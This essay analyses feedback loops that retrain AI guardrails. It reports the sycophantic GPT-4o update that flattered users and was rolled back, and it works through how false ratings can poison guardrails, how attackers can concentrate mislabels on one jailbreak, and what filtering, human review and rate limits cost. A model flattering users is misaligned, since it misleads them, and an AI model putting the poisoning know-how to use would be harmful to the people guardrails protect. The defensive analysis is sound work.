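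The ratings misled OpenAI again when it tried the update on a small number of users before the release. It compared their ratings and usage with those for the old model, and the users seemed to like the new one. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

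OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

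The reversal was fast partly because anyone who chatted with the model could see the fault. A similar drift in how a model handles attacks would be harder to notice. Jailbreakers tend to rate compliance highly, so a model that trains on ratings could gradually become easier to jailbreak without most people ever seeing the difference.

### What the defences cost

Having a person confirm each report is the most dependable protection, because a dishonest user then has to fool someone who can read the whole conversation. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming and describing each threat, which is manageable for a few threats a week but not for ratings. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each rating, a service that received 100,000 a day would need more than 400 reviewers. With human confirmation, the loop can therefore use only a small part of the available feedback, and true reports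 have to wait in the same queue as false ones.

A developer can shorten the queue by requiring review up front only for the reports that would do the most harm if they were false. A person should check any report that a request is harmless before the developer trains on it, because a false one could make the guardrail let attacks through. A false report that a request is dangerous will usually only annoy other users. The developer might act on these reports provisionally and review them later, though attackers could exploit this to get legitimate requests blocked.

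Rando and Tramèr mention a cheaper precaution for paid annotators: one person writes the prompt and another judges the answers. This needs some extra organisation but no extra labels. If 5% of annotators were dishonest and the developer paired people at random, only about 0.25% of comparisons would have a dishonest person in both roles. Most prompts containing the secret word would go to honest judges, whose labels would teach the model to ignore it.

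Weighting feedback by each user's reliability can handle far more reports than people can check, but it can also discard a lot of good feedback. Against trolls who reversed 80% of their labels on ordinary messages, Ju and colleagues' combined filter found 83% of the bad data, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. At those rates, if 80 of 200 labels were wrong, the filter would remove about 123 labels, including 57 good ones. The method also needs several labels from each person before it can estimate their reliability, so feedback from new users has to be held back or given less weight.

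A more serious problem with using this kind of filter to find attacks is that it treats people who disagree with the classifier as unreliable, and anyone who reports a new attack necessarily disagrees with the classifier that missed it. When a bank told Sangfor that its guardrail was letting gambling requests through, the guardrail was wrong about most of them, so this kind of filter could have marked the bank as a troll. It would be safer to judge users on cases whose answers people have already confirmed. Ju and colleagues did this with their paid workers, mixing in a conversation with a known answer and discarding the work of anyone who got it wrong. Ordinary users rarely label anything on request, though, so the developer would have to wait until people had reviewed enough of their reports.

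Limiting how much feedback one account can contribute has few drawbacks and causes almost no delay. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect. If each account could contribute only five ratings on a subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply that many. The limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage would allow more ratings as the data grows. A limit of 0.1% would allow 10 ratings out of 10,000, but 10,000 out of 10 million. The developer loses repeated feedback from its most active users, some of whom are the most helpful. A business customer such as the bank may need a higher limit, which it could get by proving its identity. The limit won't stop an attacker who can open hundreds of accounts unless the developer also looks for groups of accounts that vote alike.

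Regression tests, which check every new version on the same fixed cases, don't reduce the volume of feedback, but they delay each release while developers run them and look into any failures. The cases have to come from somewhere other than user feedback, or an attacker could poison the test as well as the training data. They also have to cover the behaviour that the feedback affects. General tests missed the damage in all the examples above, whether it came from false comparisons, false votes or sincere ratings. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

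Reversible updates limit the damage when other defences fail. The developer has to keep the previous version ready to run and record which feedback went into each update. OpenAI took a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o because it wanted to avoid causing new problems, while changing the system prompt was quicker. Deleting a stored policy is easier still, if someone can tell which reports produced it. The main drawback of rolling back is that the system also loses whatever it has since learned from honest users, including protection against recent attacks. If the false feedback entered the system months ago, every version since then may contain its effects. The developer would then have to remove the bad data and retrain, which is feasible for a small guardrail like Sangfor's but could be very expensive for a main model.

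The best combination for most services is probably to limit how much feedback counts from each account, filter the ratings loosely, and reserve human review for reports that would make the guardrail more permissive. A filter strict enough to stop a determined attacker would discard too many of the unusual reports that continuous learning depends on.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning and, if a system continues to learn after release, to reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns next, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*. Amendments in 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter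 into force*.

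## How errors, volume and delay limit the loop

Human review is the best protection against false feedback, but a service with millions of users can produce more alerts than its staff can read. The alerts they do read are useful only if the labels are mostly right and the fix arrives in time. The rough arithmetic below illustrates how tight each of these limits is, using invented inputs where no source is named.

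### Too many alerts

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 of them malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector would catch 900 of the 1,000 malicious conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If each alert takes three minutes to review, a day's alerts would take about 545 hours, enough to occupy about 68 people for eight hours without a break. Covering weekends would take about 95 people working five days a week.

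Only about one alert in twelve is a real attack, so nearly all the reviewers' work comes from false alarms. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the detector would catch 9 a day and the service would still need about 63 reviewers. The number of reviewers depends far more on the false positive rate. Piet and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and at that rate the service would need more than 600 reviewers.

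The reviewers never see the 100 attacks that the detector missed, so the loop can't learn from them unless someone reports them.

With so many false alarms, even a low reviewer error rate also produces many wrong labels. If reviewers judge 95% of alerts correctly, they will confirm 855 of the 900 real attacks, along with about 500 of the false alarms, so about 37% of the examples they label as harmful would be wrong. Having a second reviewer check only the confirmed alerts would reduce that share to about 3%, but it would take eight or nine more people and miss another 43 real attacks. The second check would help much less if the two reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

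A cheaper option is a second automated filter, such as a larger model that reads the whole conversation before a person does. If it passed on 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, the reviewers would receive 810 real attacks and 500 false alarms, work for about 8 people instead of 68.

The filter would discard 90 real attacks a day, probably not a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 900 attacks use a new method, and the filter passes on only 6 of these but 804 of the other 880. It still passes on 90% of attacks overall, but it discards 70% of the new ones, which the developer most needs to see. The developer could check for this by reviewing a random 200 of the discarded alerts each day. That would take ten hours and find about two real attacks a day, but only about two a week that use the new method.

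Automated attackers can add to this work. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, warns that findings generated in bulk include many false positives, which someone has to sort through.

### Random mistakes in the labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The search sometimes misses hidden goods, or finds goods that someone else put in an innocent traveller's bag. Angluin and Laird assumed that each label has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. As long as e is below one half, a learner can still reach any accuracy it needs, but it needs more examples.

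The number of extra examples follows from a short calculation. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a share r of cases. It disagrees with the label when the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

disagreement rate = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + r(1 − 2e)

If every label is correct, a perfect classifier disagrees with none of the labels and a classifier with a 10% error rate disagrees with 10% of them. If 30% of the labels are wrong, those rates rise to 30% and 34%. The better classifier still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Because the precision of an estimate improves only with the square root of the sample size, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to detect the difference.

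| Share of labels that are wrong | Examples needed, compared with perfect labels | If 4,000 perfect examples would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 4,900 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6,250 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 11,100 |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 25,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | 100,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 400,000 |

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full result for a learner that picks the best of N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking one with an error rate below ε, it is enough to have

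m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

examples. A cleverer algorithm couldn't avoid the last factor, because it also appears in a lower bound in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016). That bound covers learners that can use quantum data, and therefore ordinary ones too. Large neural networks don't fit the assumptions well, so the table is best read as a guide to how quickly the cost of bad labels rises. A moderate error rate is affordable, but the cost soars as the rate approaches one half.

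Proliferation may not supply the extra examples, because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If a reviewer mislabels one request and a language model writes 100 variants of it, all 100 will probably have the same wrong label.

Having several people label each example also improves the labels. If each person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But by the formula, the developer would then need 1.6 times as many examples as with perfect reviewers, each labelled three times, for a total of 4.8 times as many labels. Labelling each example once would take only 2.8 times as many. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, also found that voting on every example is wasteful. They suggest voting on only a small set, using the results to find the most accurate people, and giving those people the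 rest of the work.

That advice suits a developer with plenty of unlabelled examples. A developer with only 30 examples of a new attack has nothing else to label, so it is probably worth getting several opinions on each one. Those opinions need to come from different people, because someone who has misunderstood a message will usually misunderstand it again.

### Errors that more data can't fix

Extra data doesn't help in the same way when an attacker chooses the errors. Suppose a guardrail could learn either of two rules, which differ only in that one blocks requests in verse and the other allows them. Requests in verse make up 10% of traffic. A developer collects 1,000 honest examples, including 100 correctly labelled requests in verse, and an attacker adds 100 more requests in verse with the wrong label. The verse examples are now split evenly, with 100 supporting each rule, so the data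 gives no basis for choosing between them. With 10,000 times as much data in the same proportions, the split would still be even, with a million supporting each. If the guardrail learns the wrong rule, it will misclassify 10% of traffic.

The verse example is based on a proof by Kearns and Li in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which Diochnos presents in a simpler form. They showed that if an attacker controls a share of the examples equal to ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε. In the verse example, ε is 10% and the attacker's share is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Roughly, guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires fewer than 10% of the examples to be malicious.

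A small overall error rate can hide a large failure, because an attacker can concentrate the errors on one kind of attack. Suppose a training set of 100,000 examples contains 10 correctly labelled examples of a rare jailbreak. Ten mislabelled examples would cancel them out. The guardrail might then miss that jailbreak every time, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 0.01 percentage points.

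The damage an attacker can do depends on what they control. The table compares four cases in which 5% of the examples are open to error, using results from Diochnos and from Blanc's *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026).

| Source of the errors | Lowest error rate that unlimited data can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Reviewers make random mistakes | Close to 0% |
| A dishonest reviewer labels cases assigned at random | Close to 0% |
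| An attacker submits examples and labels | About 5.3% |
| An attacker picks which existing labels to change | 10% |

A dishonest reviewer who gets 5% of all cases at random will also get about 5% of the cases involving any particular attack, so honest labels will outnumber false ones for every attack. An attacker who can pick cases can concentrate false labels on one attack and outnumber the honest labels there. Developers can therefore greatly reduce this risk by assigning cases to reviewers at random, but they can't do the same with users of a public service, who always choose what they submit. Changing existing labels does more damage than adding new examples because each change also removes a correct label.

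The last two figures in the table apply to a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same request. Blanc shows that a classifier that sometimes answers at random can halve both figures. In the verse example, it could block half the requests in verse at random and be wrong about 5% of traffic instead of 10%. But it would be a poor guardrail, because a user whose request was blocked could just send it again.

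Honest reviewers can also cause errors that more labels won't fix. If most of them misread a new disguise, most of the labels for that disguise will be wrong, and further examples will only make the guardrail more confident in the mistake. The results for random errors hold only if each kind of request has more right labels than wrong ones.

### How often reviewers agree

Studies of agreement give some idea of how large e is in practice. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), three human experts judged whether 100 model responses were safe, and on average two experts agreed 82% of the time. If they all have the same error rate e and make mistakes independently, two of them will agree with probability

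A = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 82% then implies that each expert is wrong 10% of the time, so a developer using one expert's labels would need about 1.6 times as many examples. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 6%. Both estimates may be too low, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. *BabelSafe* (2026) compared people's judgments with a language model's safety labels in 13 language settings. The two agreed on 88.1% of the initial requests, 82.8% of requests rewritten as attacks, and 72.6% of responses. If the people were always right, the model's response labels would be wrong 27.4% of the time, and training on them would take almost five times as many examples as training on perfect labels. If the people and the model were equally unreliable,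 it would take about 2.2 times as many. Either increase is a concern for loops that look for failures in a model's answers.

A good automated judge seems to agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. The judge in *Intent Laundering* matched the experts' majority verdict 90% of the time, and the one in *EUDAIMONIA* matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that, on 80 examples, its judges agreed with people at least as well as people did with each other. These results support using judges for routine labelling, although the samples are small.

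Simple percentages can be misleading when most of the examples belong to one class. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which concerns harmful responses from models acting as counsellors, a judge agreed with one annotator 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kappa can be low even for good reviewers if nearly all the examples are alike, and *Intent Laundering* doesn't report it for that reason. In real traffic, where perhaps one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, two reviewers who approved everything would always agree and never catch an attack.

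Other studies found higher agreement between judges and people. Kappa was 0.64 in *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, and many disagreements were about borderline cases. It was between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi in *IndicSafeEval* (2026), where the annotators followed the same written policy and scoring guidelines as the judge. Clear shared rules probably raise agreement, but they can also lead a person and a judge to miss the same attack.

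### What each hour of delay costs

The number of successful attacks before a fix is roughly

attempts per hour × success rate × hours exposed

If attackers make 50 attempts an hour and 20% succeed, there are 10 successes an hour. The table applies this rate to Sangfor's times for an ordinary automated round, a round with reinforcement learning and the slowest manual round. The third column assumes that attempts double every day as news of the attack spreads. The last column is for a rarer and more serious attack, with one attempt an hour and a 1% success rate.

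| Hours exposed | Successes at a steady rate | Successes if attempts double daily | Chance that the rare attack succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160 | 200 | 15% |
| 24 | 240 | 350 | 21% |
| 90 | 900 | 4,300 | 60% |

If an attack succeeds at a steady rate, cutting the delay from 90 hours to 16 prevents 740 successes. If the attack is spreading, the same cut prevents about 4,100, so speed matters most against attacks that people are likely to copy.

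But these times exclude the time taken to discover the attack. If the attack had already been working for three weeks when staff began to confirm it, it would have succeeded 5,040 times by then. The total would be 5,940 with the slow fix and 5,200 with the fast one, a reduction of only about 12%. Finding the attack a week earlier would prevent 1,680 successes, more than twice as many as the faster retraining would.

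An update may not stop the attack completely either. If it cuts the success rate from 20% to 1%, the attack will still succeed once every two hours. After about 13 days, these later successes will outnumber the 160 that occurred during the 16-hour round.

### When threats arrive faster than fixes

Retraining time also determines how many threats a team can handle. Ming and colleagues counted 15 threats in two months, or 7.5 a month. Staff working by hand could handle three or four a month, so the backlog would have grown by about four a month. After a year at that rate, the backlog would have reached about 48 threats, and a new one at the back of the queue would have waited more than a year for a fix.

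Each round takes 16 hours, so the automated system could in principle complete about 45 rounds a month, which leaves it plenty of spare capacity. People spend two hours on each threat, or about 15 hours a month.

These figures are reliable only if the two months were typical, and there may have been an unusual burst of attacks. A better loop can also lengthen the list of known threats by finding some that people would have missed. A growing list might therefore mean that attacks are becoming more common or that the company is getting better at noticing them.

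Matching the average number of arrivals isn't enough, because threats don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and handling times both vary at random, the average time from a threat's arrival to its fix is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 7.5 arrivals a month, a team that can handle 8 would take two months on average to fix a threat. A team that can handle 10 would take about 12 days, and one that can handle 15 about 4 days. A team that is always busy will therefore be slow, even if it is just keeping up. If it can't get more capacity, it can fix the attacks doing the most harm first.

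### Learning from late feedback

Online learning theory studies systems that make a series of decisions and learn from the results as they go. It measures them by regret, which is the number of mistakes a system makes minus the number made by the best single classifier, chosen with hindsight and never changed:

regret = system's mistakes − best fixed classifier's mistakes

Suppose the system chooses among N classifiers for T decisions. A standard method chooses at random each time, and gives less weight to classifiers that have made more mistakes. If the system learns the right answer immediately after each decision, its expected regret is at most

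√(T ln N / 2)

If each answer arrives d decisions late, the bound becomes

√((d + 1) T ln N / 2)

A simple way to achieve this is to run d + 1 copies of the method and let them take turns. Each copy receives the answer from its last turn before its next one. The bound rises because each copy learns from only a small share of the decisions. With 1,000 classifiers and a million decisions, the bound is about 1,860 extra mistakes without delay and about 18,600 if the answers arrive 99 decisions late.

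The theoretical bound on regret is very weak for a large service, even though regret grows only with the square root of the delay. A service with 10 million conversations a day makes about 6.7 million decisions during a 16-hour delay. Over the first month, the bound would allow extra mistakes on 28% of all conversations. The actual number could be far lower, but such a bound can't show that the service is catching attacks that make up 0.01% of its traffic.

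A low regret may also mean very little, because even the best fixed classifier may be poor. Suppose an attacker uses ten methods in turn, for 100 attempts each, and each available classifier blocks only one of them. The best fixed classifier misses 900 of the 1,000 attacks, so a system that also misses 900 has a regret of zero. A system that learned to block each method after ten successes would have a regret of −800, but 100 attacks would still succeed.

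When an attacker keeps changing method, comparing the delay with the time between changes is more useful. If the attacker switches once a week, a loop that takes 16 hours to fix each method blocks the current one about 90% of the time, and a loop that takes 90 hours blocks it 46% of the time. If the attacker switches every day, the 16-hour loop blocks the current method a third of the time and the 90-hour loop never does. These figures assume that training on one method does nothing against the next, which is slightly too pessimistic given Sangfor's results. They also assume that the attacker always has another method ready, which won't be true of attackers who only copy published ones.

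The theory also assumes that the answer eventually arrives for every decision. No answer arrives for an attack that nobody reports or detects, or for a hidden trigger that reviewers never encounter.

### Fixing one problem can worsen another

A developer can catch more attacks by making the detector more sensitive. Suppose this raises the true positive rate from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The detector would catch 50 more attacks a day, but false alarms would rise to about 50,000 a day. The service would need 318 reviewers instead of 68, which is five more reviewers for each extra attack caught per day.

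The developer could ask reviewers to work faster instead. If they spent half as long on each alert, 34 people could do the work of 68. But if their error rate doubled from 5% to 10% as a result, 55% of the examples they labelled as harmful would be wrong without a second check, up from 37%. Hurrying could affect accuracy less or more than this, but because false alarms are so common, even a modest loss of accuracy can spoil the training data.

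Requiring more evidence improves quality but takes longer. If an attack produces two unusual conversations a day, a group will take 15 days to reach Sangfor's minimum of 30. A minimum of five would reduce this to two and a half days, but staff would have to look at many more groups that turned out to be noise.

Skipping staff confirmation would save Sangfor about two hours a round. If 10 attacks succeed an hour, 20 would succeed in that time. But if staff would have rejected one failure in ten, a loop without them would train on a nonexistent threat about every six weeks. For most attacks, avoiding this seems worth a two-hour delay, and a developer in a hurry would do better to shorten discovery or the release review.

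A temporary filter rule can reduce the pressure to rush a full update. Suppose the update takes 16 hours, but after two hours staff add a rule that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Successful attacks before the update would fall from 160 to 90. If the rule also blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, a service with 10 million a day would refuse about 5,800 of them in the remaining 14 hours, or roughly 80 for each attack prevented. Few companies would accept that to stop a chatbot from swearing, but it could be well worth it if attackers were getting useful help with a weapon.
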